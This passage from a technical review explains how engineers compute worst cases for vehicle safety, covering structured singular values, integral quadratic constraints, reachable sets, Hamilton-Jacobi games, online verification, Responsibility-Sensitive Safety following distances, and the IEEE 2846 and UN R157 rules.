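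$$0 = 1 - P + \frac{P^2}{g^2}, \qquad P = \frac{g^2 \pm g\sqrt{g^2 - 4}}{2}$$

The square root is real only if $g$ is at least 2, which is the gain. Over a limited period the disturbance has less time to build up a deviation, and the Riccati equation can have a solution for a smaller $g$:

| $g$ | Penalty $g^2$ | Solution exists for periods shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 seconds |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.5 seconds |
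| 1.9 | 3.61 | 17.2 seconds |
| 2 or more | 4 or more | No limit |

Read the other way, the table gives the gain for each length of manoeuvre. Over 5.5 seconds, for example, the gain is 1.5.

Ma and Peng assumed only that the penalty $R$ on the disturbance is positive, which does not guarantee a finite worst case. With $R = 1$ and $w$ held at 1 for ten seconds, the integral of $x^2$ is 28.1 and the penalty term is 10, so the total harm is 18.1. Doubling the disturbance quadruples both terms and raises the harm to 72.4. Each further doubling quadruples the harm again, so it has no maximum. A quadratic worst-case problem has a finite answer only if $R$ is at least the square of the system's energy gain over the period. The earlier example, $\dot x = -x + w$ with $R = 2$, met this condition because its energy gain is 1.

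If the computed manoeuvre keeps growing from one iteration to the next, the gain exceeds $\sqrt R$, but the vehicle is not necessarily dangerous. The engineer then has to raise the penalty or put a fixed limit on the disturbance. Ma and Peng's truck and car studies had fixed limits on steering and braking, so this problem does not affect their results.

### Several uncertain parameters

So far the matrices have been known exactly. A real car's mass changes with its load, and its tyres grip differently when they are worn or wet. Engineers handle this by separating the model into a known part $M$ and a block $\Delta$ that contains the uncertain parameters, each scaled so that its permitted range is from $-1$ to $1$:

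$$\Delta = \mathrm{diag}(\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots, \delta_N)$$

Signals travel from $M$ through $\Delta$ and back again. The loop is on the edge of instability when some oscillation returns from this trip unchanged, which happens when $\det(I - M\Delta) = 0$. The *structured singular value*, written $\mu$, measures how little the parameters have to change for that to happen:

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min \{ \text{size of } \Delta : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0 \}}$$

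The size of $\Delta$ is its largest entry in absolute value, and $\mu$ is zero if no $\Delta$ of the permitted form satisfies the equation. Because $M$ depends on the frequency of the oscillation, the engineer needs the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies. Roos, Döll and Biannic (2012), in *Flight Control Laws*, define the robustness margin as one divided by that largest value. If the largest $\mu$ is 0.8, the margin is 1.25, and every parameter could go 25 per cent beyond its permitted range before the loop might become unstable.

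The diagonal form of $\Delta$ makes a large difference, as a case with two parameters shows:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(I - M\Delta) = 1 - \delta_1 \delta_2$$

The determinant is zero when both parameters equal 1, and no smaller pair makes it zero, so $\mu = 1$. If the engineer ignored the structure and allowed $\Delta$ to be any two-by-two matrix, a single off-diagonal entry of 0.1 would destabilise the loop. The margin would look ten times smaller than it is, because the analysis would include an interaction between the parameters that does not exist in the vehicle.

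With two parameters the calculation fits on one line, but no known method computes $\mu$ exactly in reasonable time for every large problem. The problem is NP-hard, a result that *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) traces to Braatz, Young, Doyle and Morari (1994) and to Toker and Özbay (1998). As the paper outlines, any quadratic programme, which finds the extreme value of a quadratic function within linear limits, can be converted into a question about the $\mu$ of a suitable matrix with little extra work. A fast exact method for $\mu$ would therefore solve all quadratic programmes quickly. Some are very hard because each corner of the permitted region may be a separate local maximum, and a box with 30 parameters has more than a billion corners.

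Engineers therefore compute bounds on either side of $\mu$. An upper bound comes from rescaling the signals inside the loop by a diagonal matrix $D$, which is like changing the units in which one measures them:

$$\mu(M) \;\le\; \min_D \; \bar\sigma\left( D M D^{-1} \right)$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the largest singular value, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Changing units changes $\bar\sigma$ but not whether the loop is stable, so one may pick the units that give the lowest value. In the two-parameter example, making the second unit ten times finer turns both entries of $M$ into 1, and the bound then equals the true $\mu$. Finding the best $D$ is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably because every local optimum is also a global one.

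The result is not always exact. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) restates the known result that the scaling bound is always exact for up to three blocks of the most general kind, whose entries may be any complex numbers, and proves that the limit rises to five if $M$ is real. The bound can be conservative for vehicle parameters such as mass, which are real numbers, because the basic scaling also allows complex values, as though the mass could delay the signal passing through it. Roos and colleagues remove part of this conservatism by adding a second set of scalings that takes account of which parameters are real.

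Finding a set of parameter values that destabilises the loop gives a lower bound on $\mu$, much as Kou found steering inputs that rolled the simulated vehicles. When all the parameters are real, the usual algorithms often fail to converge and return a lower bound of zero. Roos and colleagues avoid this by first adding a small complex part to each parameter, which makes the problem easier to solve. They then move from that solution to the nearest real parameter values that put the loop on the edge of instability. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) estimates the lower bound from data.

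Frequency is another, more dangerous source of error, because it can make an upper bound wrong. Most programs compute $\mu$ at a list of frequencies, but a flexible structure can have a very narrow peak between two of them, and the computed margin is then larger than the real one. Roos and colleagues instead compute the bound at one frequency, raise it slightly, and calculate the whole interval of frequencies over which the raised bound remains valid. They remove that interval and repeat the process on the remaining frequencies until all are covered. If the gap between the upper and lower bounds is still too wide, they split the parameter ranges into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. This can bring the bounds as close together as desired, but the number of pieces may grow very quickly with the number of parameters.

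### Replacing a part by an inequality

A tyre's sideways force follows a curve whose exact shape depends on the road, so a single uncertain number cannot describe it. The method of *integral quadratic constraints*, which Megretski and Rantzer set out in 1997, works without the exact curve. The engineer replaces the difficult part of the model, here the tyre, with an inequality that the part is known to satisfy, then proves a bound that holds for anything satisfying that inequality.

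Let $v$ be the signal that enters the part and $z$ the signal that leaves it. Seiler and Venkataraman (2023), in *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, give two common inequalities. If the part amplifies signals by at most a factor $\beta$, then

$$\int_0^T \left( \beta^2 v^2 - z^2 \right) dt \ge 0$$

If the part is a curve without memory that lies between the straight lines $z = \alpha v$ and $z = \beta v$, then

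$$\int_0^T (z - \alpha v)(\beta v - z)\, dt \ge 0$$

The second inequality suits a tyre, whose force lies between zero and the straight line that continues its initial slope. Write $s(v,z)$ for the expression under the integral, and let the rest of the vehicle follow $\dot x = Ax + Hz + Ew$, where $v$ and the output $y$ are weighted sums of the state. The engineer looks for a matrix $P$ with $P(T) \ge 0$ and a number $\lambda \ge 0$ such that, for all values of $x$, $z$ and $w$,

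$$\dot V + y^\top y - g^2 w^\top w + \lambda\, s(v,z) \le 0, \qquad V = x^\top P x$$

Integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$V(T) - V(0) + \int_0^T y^\top y\,dt - g^2 \int_0^T w^\top w\,dt + \lambda \int_0^T s(v,z)\,dt \le 0$$

The stored energy is zero at the start and not negative at the end, and the last integral is not negative because the part satisfies its constraint. Dropping these terms leaves $\|y\| \le g\|w\|$. This is called a *dissipation argument*. Checking its condition for all $x$, $z$ and $w$ needs no simulation, because the left-hand side is quadratic and we only have to test whether a certain matrix has a positive eigenvalue. A computer can search for $P$, $\lambda$ and the smallest $g^2$ together, and this search is convex.

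The choice of inequality determines how conservative the result is. Suppose $\dot x = -0.5x + z + w$, where the unknown part $z$ always opposes the deviation $x$ with a magnitude of at most $0.2|x|$. Since $z$ can only add damping, the energy gain is at most 2. The inequality $|z| \le 0.2|x|$ alone also allows $z$ to increase the deviation. In the worst case, $z = 0.2x$, the equation becomes $\dot x = -0.3x + w$ and the bound rises to 3.33. The sector inequality with $\alpha = -0.2$ and $\beta = 0$ keeps the information about direction and gives a bound of 2 again.

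This kind of loss is built into the method because, as *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems via IQCs* (2026) points out, an inequality describes a set of possible parts and the vehicle has only one of them. Engineers can shrink the set by imposing several inequalities at once, each with its own $\lambda$, or by applying an inequality to filtered versions of $v$ and $z$, so that it can constrain slow and fast signals differently. *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) replaces the quadratic expressions with polynomials of higher degree, which can follow a curve more closely. On two systems for which sector inequalities gave conservative results, the polynomials certified sets of starting states from which the system returns to rest. Using these polynomials makes the optimisation problem larger.

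### Manoeuvres of limited length

An emergency lane change lasts a few seconds, but much of classical robustness theory concerns long-term behaviour. Seiler and colleagues note that a time-varying system can be stable when frozen at any instant and still have deviations that grow without bound, so stability at each moment does not guarantee safety during a manoeuvre. A brief surge in deviations can also make a short manoeuvre dangerous without affecting long-term behaviour.

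*Worst-Case Finite-Horizon Analysis of Perturbed LQR via the Performance Estimation Problem* (Couthures, Bianchin and Hendrickx, 2026) gives a small example of such a surge. In a system with two state variables, the worst permitted change of parameters raises the cost over two time steps from 2 to 3.25. Both eigenvalues, which determine whether deviations die away in the long run, are zero before and after the change, so a test based on them would show no deterioration.

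The dissipation argument works over a period of any length, provided that $P$ may vary with time. This makes computation harder, because the unknown is a whole function $P(t)$ and the inequality has to hold at infinitely many instants. The common remedy is to build $P(t)$ from a few fixed curves, such as cubic splines, and to check the inequality on a grid of time points. Restricting $P$ raises the bound, which is safe, but checking only grid points lowers it, possibly below the true worst case, which would make it invalid.

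Seiler and colleagues correct for this by alternating between two calculations. They first solve the gridded problem to choose the multipliers, the free numbers such as $\lambda$ that weight the inequalities. Then they hold the multipliers fixed and integrate the corresponding Riccati equation backwards, adjusting $g$ by bisection. The integration needs no hand-picked grid or splines, so the second value of $g$ is reliable up to the accuracy of the numerical solver. *Finite Horizon Worst-Case Analysis of Linear Time-Varying Systems Applied to Launch Vehicle* (Biertümpfel, Pholdee and colleagues, 2021) uses the Riccati equation as its only test and searches for good multipliers with an evolutionary algorithm. That search is not convex and may miss the best multipliers, but any that pass the test give a valid bound, and poor ones only make it looser. Failing to find the worst steering input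 is much more serious, because it makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

Seiler and colleagues showed how tight such a bound can be by analysing a two-link robot arm over a five-second movement. Small torques disturb the arm, and the joint between the links contains an unmodelled effect with a gain of up to 0.8. They proved that the final-output gain, from the disturbing torques to the error in the two joint angles, is at most 0.0592. The calculation took 103 seconds on a laptop. They then computed the exact gain for 100 random versions of the unknown joint. The largest was 0.0577, so the proved bound is at most 2.6 per cent above the true worst case. For disturbances of size 5, the bound corresponds to a combined angle error of 17.0 degrees, and the largest computed gain to 16.5 degrees. Without the feedback controller, the bound was 941.6.

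Both figures are for a linear approximation of the arm, and the uncertain part was of a kind that the inequalities describe well. Constant parameters are harder to describe. The simplest inequalities apply the same limit at every instant, so they cannot distinguish a tyre stiffness that is unknown but fixed from one that changes over time in the most harmful way, and the resulting bound covers both.

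Couthures and colleagues address this by making the trajectory itself the unknown. If one fixed matrix $\Delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ turns the states $x_0, x_1, \dots$ into the perturbations $v_0, v_1, \dots$, then the sequences satisfy

$$\varepsilon^2 X^\top X - V^\top V \succeq 0$$

where $X$ and $V$ have these vectors as their columns and $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The converse also holds, so the inequality captures exactly what it means for the parameters to stay constant. The simple method keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, which compares each $v_k$ with its own $x_k$ and ignores the links between different times. To make the full problem solvable, Couthures and colleagues drop one non-convex condition, which again leaves an upper bound. They then search for an actual bad set of parameters to obtain a lower bound. In their test the new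 upper bound was lower than the one from simple inequalities, but a gap to the worst case found remained, and it widened with the length of the manoeuvre before levelling off.

The search also showed that the worst parameters depend on how long the manoeuvre lasts. In one example, the worst parameters made the state spiral for manoeuvres of up to five time steps, but made it return slowly along a straight line for those of six or more. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the worst car for a two-second swerve is also the worst for a ten-second one.

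Two other recent extensions bring the theory closer to questions about vehicles. A rollover depends on the largest roll angle, but an energy gain only limits the angle's total over time. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) uses bounds on such peaks. It adds a term for the state at the end of the period, which also makes it possible to use inequalities that would otherwise hold only over an infinite time. *Robust Control Design and Analysis Based on Lifting Linearization of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) allows for a starting state that is not known exactly, such as that of a car already slightly off course when it begins to swerve, with separate limits for different groups of state variables.

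### Nonlinear vehicles along a planned path

Everything above assumes that the vehicle is linear apart from the parts that an inequality covers. For a manoeuvre with a planned path, Seiler and Venkataraman replace the nonlinear model with a linear one that is accurate near that path and whose matrices change with time. The uncertain parts respond to the planned motion as well as to deviations from it, so they can push the vehicle off its path even without an outside disturbance. To include this effect, the model has an additional state that always equals 1. The dissipation argument then bounds the total deviation. Seiler and Venkataraman leave out the error of the linear approximation, which they assume to be negligible, so they prove the bound only for the approximation and not for the vehicle itself.

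Biertümpfel, Theis and Pfifer, in *Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Along Uncertain Trajectories*, set out to close this gap. They treat the approximation error as one more uncertain quantity with a known limit. Their example is a pendulum 1.25 metres long that swings for ten seconds while its mass falls from 3 to 2 kilograms. The mass may differ from plan by a quarter of a kilogram, and a disturbing force of size 1 acts on it. They compared three estimates of how far the pendulum can stray from its planned angle:

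| Method | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Conventional linear analysis with uncertain mass | 2.4° |
| Worst of 3,465 simulations of the nonlinear pendulum | 16.2° |
| New upper bound | 31.2° |

The conventional analysis is wrong, since simulations exceeded its upper limit almost sevenfold. In its model, the uncertain mass only multiplies existing deviations, so a wrong mass has no effect on a pendulum that is exactly on its path. A real pendulum that is heavier than planned leaves the path even if it starts exactly on it. The same mistake would be easy to make with a lorry whose load is heavier than the value used in its controller.

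The new bound is nearly twice the worst simulation result. Biertümpfel and colleagues give two reasons for the gap: the simulations may have missed the worst case, and the bound allows the mass to change arbitrarily fast, which no simulated mass did. The bound took 18 seconds to compute, and the simulations took 249.

The paper describes the 31.2-degree bound as guaranteed, but that is not fully justified. Its limit on the approximation error comes from sampling the nonlinear equations, and a sample can miss the largest error. The samples also covered only angles within 10 degrees of the plan, although the paper's simulations strayed by 16.2 degrees and the final bound permits 31.2. The error in the gravity term grows roughly with the square of the deviation, so at 31.2 degrees it can be nearly ten times as large as at 10.

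A sound version would assume a range of deviations, bound the approximation error over that whole range, and then check that the resulting deviations stay inside it throughout the manoeuvre. If they do not, the engineer has to assume a wider range. This raises the error bound, which in turn raises the computed deviations. For a violent manoeuvre there may be no range that works, in which case the method proves nothing even if the vehicle is safe.

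The approximation error can be bounded without sampling. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) derives limits on this error from the second derivatives of the equations. It uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single numbers, so the limits hold for every point in the chosen range. A graphics processor can compute them fast enough to repeat the calculation while a controller is running. The limits are larger than the true errors because interval arithmetic treats quantities that rise and fall together as if each could take its worst value independently.

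## How are worst cases of traffic defined and computed?

For an automated car in traffic, the disturbance is mostly what other drivers do. The test drivers of the Isuzu Trooper could only steer that vehicle and press its pedals, but an automated car has to cope with the steering and pedal inputs of every driver nearby. Harm is simpler to define than in the study of rollovers, because two cars collide if they occupy the same piece of road at the same moment. Engineers therefore usually compute where each car could be, instead of searching for the single most harmful input. If the reachable set of the car under test never overlaps the space that others could occupy, no collision is possible within the disturbance set.

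### Moving sets of states forward

The simplest way to describe a set of states is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. A *zonotope* is more flexible. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, called generators, and contains every point that one can reach from the centre by adding between $-1$ and $1$ times each generator:

$$Z = \Big\{ c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \Big\}$$

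Matthias Althoff and colleagues have applied such sets to road vehicles in several papers since 2010. Zonotopes suit the task because a linear map turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope. To advance a zonotope by one time step, the program multiplies its centre and generators by the model's matrix $A$, then adds new generators for the possible effects of the disturbance during that step.

Suppose sensors observe another car at 20 metres per second, with its position known to within 0.5 metres and its speed to within 0.5 metres per second. It may accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. Writing each state as (position, speed), the starting zonotope has the centre $(0, 20)$ and the generators $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. One second later the centre is $(20, 20)$ and the generators are

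$$(0.5,\, 0), \qquad (0.5,\, 0.5), \qquad (2,\, 4)$$

The new generator, $(2, 4)$, comes from the acceleration and reflects that a car that has sped up is both further ahead and faster. Adding up the first entries gives a position of 20 metres, plus or minus 3. After two seconds the position is 40 metres, plus or minus 9.5, and the uncertainty keeps growing because the other driver can still choose how to accelerate.

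Boxes cannot represent dependencies between variables, which can make them very conservative. For example, a car might sway about the centre of its lane so that the point given by its sideways position and suitably scaled sideways speed rotates about zero by 45 degrees every second. A square of possible states, extending 0.1 units either side of zero, rotates too and returns to its starting position after eight seconds. A program that draws a new upright box around the rotated square every second enlarges the box by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ each time, so after eight seconds it extends 1.6 units either side, sixteen times too far. A zonotope rotates with the states and does not grow.

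Zonotopes gain generators at every step, so programs regularly replace each one with a simpler zonotope that contains it. If the vehicle model is nonlinear, the program linearises it and adds a set large enough to cover the error. The program also has to cover the vehicle's motion between time steps. Each of these measures enlarges the computed set, so it over-approximates the states the vehicle can reach. If the computed set touches no obstacle, the plan is safe for every disturbance the model allows, but the plan may also be safe if the set does touch one.

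The shapes of obstacles must also be described. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, enclose a car 3.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide in an octagon because its heading is uncertain as well as its position. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) describes a check on a scenario from CommonRoad, a database of traffic situations, in which a car follows a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. Six other vehicles produced 170 forbidden regions, each valid for a tenth of a second, and the road edge had to be split into 460 convex pieces.

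### A game between the car and its surroundings

Forward reachable sets test one plan with a fixed controller, much like Ma and Peng's one-player problem. Engineers can also work backwards from a collision to find the states from which even perfect driving could not avoid it. This is a two-player problem, and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves it for nonlinear vehicles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method.

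Let the state follow $\dot x = f(x, a, b)$, where the car chooses $a$ and its surroundings choose $b$, and let $g(x)$ be the clearance to the nearest obstacle, which is zero or negative in a collision. The game starts at a time $t < 0$ and ends at time 0. Its value $v(x,t)$ is the smallest clearance that occurs in that time when the car does its best to keep clear and the surroundings do their best to prevent it. The value satisfies

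$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\, H(x, \nabla v)\} = 0, \qquad v(x, 0) = g(x)$$

$$H(x, p) = \max_{a} \min_{b} \; p^\top f(x, a, b)$$

Computers solve this equation backwards from time 0. The surroundings can force a collision from any state with $v \le 0$. From any other state, the choice of $a$ that attains the maximum keeps the car safe, so the calculation also supplies a controller. Without the minimum with zero, $v$ would measure the clearance only at the end of the period, and a car that hit a pedestrian earlier would count as safe if it was clear of them by then.

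The surroundings' choice $b$ can depend on $a$, even though a gust of wind doesn't react to the steering. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for whatever the car has chosen. The gradient $\nabla v$ is the costate from Ma and Peng's search, now known for every state instead of along a single trajectory. With a linear model and quadratic harm, the equation without the minimum reduces to their two-player Riccati equation.

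Car-following gives an example that can be solved by hand. Let $d$ be the gap and $c$ the speed at which it closes, so that $\dot d = -c$ and $\dot c = a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the accelerations of the follower and the lead car. The follower can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and the lead car at up to 4. If the game lasts long enough for the speeds to equalise, the value for a closing gap is

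$$v = d - \frac{c^2}{8}$$

The slopes of $v$ are 1 with respect to the gap $d$ and $-c/4$ with respect to the closing speed $c$. Both cars brake as hard as they can, which gives $H = -c + 2c - c = 0$, so $v$ no longer changes with time and the equation holds. A follower closing at 10 metres per second can therefore avoid a crash if and only if the gap is larger than 12.5 metres.

In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that the standard theorem on the boundary between safe and unsafe states lacked a condition: for each $a$, the velocities that the surroundings can bring about must form a convex set. In their counterexample, a vehicle moves steadily towards a single forbidden point. It chooses a sideways speed between $-1$ and $1$, and the surroundings add either $-1$ or $+1$. The value on the line leading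 to the point is exactly zero, so the old theorem implies that the vehicle can't avoid the point. But it can escape by choosing zero, because the surroundings will push it off the line, and it can then steer in the same direction. If the surroundings could add any speed between $-1$ and $1$, they could cancel its choice exactly. Hirsch and colleagues don't think practitioners need to worry about this, and models in which the disturbance adds to the motion and can take any value in a range meet the condition anyway.

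Computing time and memory are a much greater obstacle, because the usual programs store $v$ on a grid of states, as dynamic programming does. With 100 points for each state variable, five variables need about 80 gigabytes and six need 8 terabytes. The vehicle model that Fan and colleagues use has six state variables for a single car: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate. Grid methods are therefore limited to about five dimensions unless the engineer accepts a coarse grid or can exploit special structure.

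Bansal and colleagues describe several ways around this problem. Some systems can be split into smaller subsystems that share variables, and the subsystems' reachable sets can be combined exactly. This made a ten-dimensional model of a hovering quadrotor tractable. For other systems, the engineer can treat an awkward state variable as if an adversary controlled it, which removes a dimension and errs on the side of safety but makes the result more conservative. For linear models, the generalised Hopf formula allows the problem to be solved by optimisation, one state at a time, without a grid.

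Adding vehicles increases the computation as much as adding detail does. Solving the game separately for each pair of cars takes little computation, but the best way to escape one car may lead into another. The direct method could not solve the game for even three aircraft. Researchers handled that case by combining the pairwise solutions with a separate optimisation that determines which vehicle avoids which.

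### Keeping a way out

A car does not need to solve the whole game in advance if it checks its own plans while driving. *Online verification* does this in a short cycle:

1. Predict all the space that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds.
2. Take the next short piece of the intended plan, attach a fallback to the end of it, such as braking to a standstill, and compute the car's reachable set for both together.
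3. If this set stays clear of the predicted space, carry out the piece. If it does not, or if the computation is late, follow the fallback from the previous cycle.

The car starts at rest, which is safe, and begins a manoeuvre only when it has already verified a way to end it safely. By induction, it always has a verified safe way to end its manoeuvre, however bad the proposed plans are, so any software can propose them, including a neural network. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model picks the manoeuvre and reachability analysis checks it. The system uses the most likely movement of other cars to check plans against the traffic rules, but uses all their possible movements to rule out collisions.

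Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff developed this approach in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). Earlier work had shown that automatic lane changes on a Cadillac SRX could be verified this way, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). The same paper puts the time available for each check at 10 to 100 milliseconds.

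The prediction in the first step normally covers only legal movements. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows how to compute them on a road with a no-passing sign. The method limits the coefficients $\alpha_i of the zonotope. Each choice of coefficients represents one way of driving, so removing the choices that break a rule at any moment also removes everything that follows from them. Computing everywhere the other car could go and then cutting out the forbidden regions is not enough, because some remaining positions may be reachable only by breaking the rule first. For example, a driver may be able to reach a stretch of the proper lane beyond a slower vehicle only by overtaking illegally.

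### Learned reachable sets

Fan and colleagues tested whether a neural network could speed up the calculation. They ran a conventional verification program, NNV, on randomly chosen starting sets and trained a network on a million examples to predict the set one step later. In 100 random runs with a single car on a straight road five metres wide, they compared the two over five steps:

| | NNV | Neural network |
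|---|---|---|
| Computing time per step | 10.25 s | 0.099 s |
| Share of NNV's set covered, first step | 100% | 98.6% |
| Share of NNV's set covered, fifth step | 100% | 95.1% |

The network was about 100 times faster, and both methods classified every run the same way, as safe or unsafe. They also agreed in another 100 runs with a second car ahead. However, the network still takes half a second for five steps, well above the limit of 100 milliseconds.

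The missing five per cent matters more than the speed because it consists of positions that the car could occupy but the prediction excludes. The result is therefore no longer an over-approximation, and "no overlap" no longer proves safety. The error also grows from step to step, because each prediction is the input to the next. Even after a hundred matching verdicts, the true rate of disagreement could still be about three per cent. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could occasionally misjudge safety.

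Their fallback also differs from the one in the cycle above. The car checks its current control signal for one second ahead and brakes at 3 metres per second squared if the check fails, but nobody has verified that braking will then be enough. At 8 metres per second, the highest starting speed in the tests, stopping at that rate takes 2.7 seconds and 10.7 metres, so a plan can be free of collisions for one second and still leave the car too close to an obstacle to stop.

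Engineers can restore the guarantee in a separate step. If they can prove a limit on the network's error, they can enlarge every predicted set by that amount. They could also use the network to choose among plans and have a conventional method check only the chosen one. When a network has learned the value $v$ of the game, it does not have to be accurate to be useful. It is enough to prove, for all states in the relevant region and all times in the period, that

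$$v \le g \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla v) \ge 0$$

The car can then always choose $a$ so that $v$ does not fall, whatever the surroundings do. Since the clearance $g$ is never below $v$, a car that starts with $v > 0$ keeps a positive clearance. As in the dissipation argument, it is enough to find a function that satisfies an inequality, without solving an equation. Proving the inequality for a large network is hard, and Bansal and colleagues report such guarantees only for some cases.

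### The following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

School physics is enough to calculate the worst case in simple situations. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did this for driving rules they call *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. The rules express the legal duty of care as formulas, starting with the principle that a driver should not hit someone from behind.

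Consider a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ in the same lane. The front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to notice, during which it might be accelerating at up to $a_{\max}$, and then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. In the worst case all of these take their extreme values. The rear car covers

$$v_r \rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max} \rho^2$$

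before it starts braking, by which time its speed is $v_r + \rho a_{\max}$. It needs a further $(v_r + \rho a_{\max})^2 / 2 b_{\min}$ to stop. The front car stops after $v_f^2 / 2 b_{\max}$. The smallest safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

$$d_{\min} = v_r \rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max} \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\max})^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}$$

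For two cars at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3, own braking of at least 4 and lead braking of at most 8 metres per second squared, this gives

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43.2 \text{ metres}$$

The cars in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, which drove 40 metres apart at this speed, would have been slightly too close.

Comparing stopping distances is valid only if the gap is smallest when both cars have stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ensure this by assuming that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$. They also suggest raising $b_{\min}$ for automated cars, which can brake better than most people do, but the formula can then give too small a gap. For example, a rear car that travels at 30 m/s, reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56.25 metres, and a front car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² stops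 in 50 metres, so the formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres. But the cars are closest when their speeds are equal, after 2.5 seconds, and by then the gap has shrunk by 12.5 metres, as in the example of the game.

To avoid a crash, the rear car must also respond correctly once the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, which RSS calls a dangerous situation. It may accelerate at no more than $a_{\max}$ for the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, it cannot hit the front car during this response, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. This is the same induction as in online verification, with the formula for $d_{\min}$ in place of computed sets.

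A car can apply the rule to each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for a car behind it, which could conflict with braking for one in front. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake, so the distances they travel add up instead of partly cancelling. With the numbers above, the safe gap is 136 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs of the rules for both directions.

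### Which behaviour must a car allow for?

A disturbance set for other road users is much harder to choose than a range of steering angles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show what happens if the set includes every possible behaviour. When $b_{\max}$ is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as though it were standing still, and the gap in the example rises from 43 to 68 metres. On a road with several lanes, a car surrounded by others cannot rule out a collision if they may swerve into it. An oncoming car on a country road could move two metres sideways in about a second, so a car that had to allow for this could never use such a road.

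Restricting the set to lawful or reasonable behaviour makes driving possible, but the guarantee then covers only that behaviour. Suppose the lead car in the example brakes at 9.81 metres per second squared, the limit in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, instead of 8. A follower that keeps the prescribed 43.2 metres and does no more than the rules require hits it at 6 metres per second (22 km/h). A follower that doesn't accelerate while it responds, and then brakes at 8, stops with 28 metres to spare. The formula is therefore conservative about how the follower drives, but it includes no margin for a lead driver who brakes harder than assumed.

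RSS also defines who is to blame for an accident. A car that follows the rules may still be in accidents, but it does not cause them as long as the formulas match what a court would consider reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the numbers in the formulas. A manufacturer that chose its own could make its cars quicker and more pleasant to ride in by assuming that other people drive gently.

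IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, lists traffic scenarios and defines the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that an automated vehicle's safety model must take into account in each. It does not prescribe a particular model, and RSS is one of those that could meet it. The IEEE working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Developers still have to set numerical values for the assumptions, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating them.

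The standard is still active, and IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The amendment was on sale as an approved draft, with the formal edition due that summer. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, so the firms whose cars must allow for the standard's assumptions are largely the ones that write them. Government agencies attend only occasionally, as observers.

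UN Regulation 157 is binding law and more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane in place of the driver. According to the United Nations treaty record, it has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, but an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

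The regulation's treatment of *cut-ins*, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, draws the edge of a disturbance set explicitly. In the text that Lexploria reproduces, the system has to avoid a collision if the other car is slower and keeps its speed, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A further condition concerns the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$. It has to be longer than

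$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

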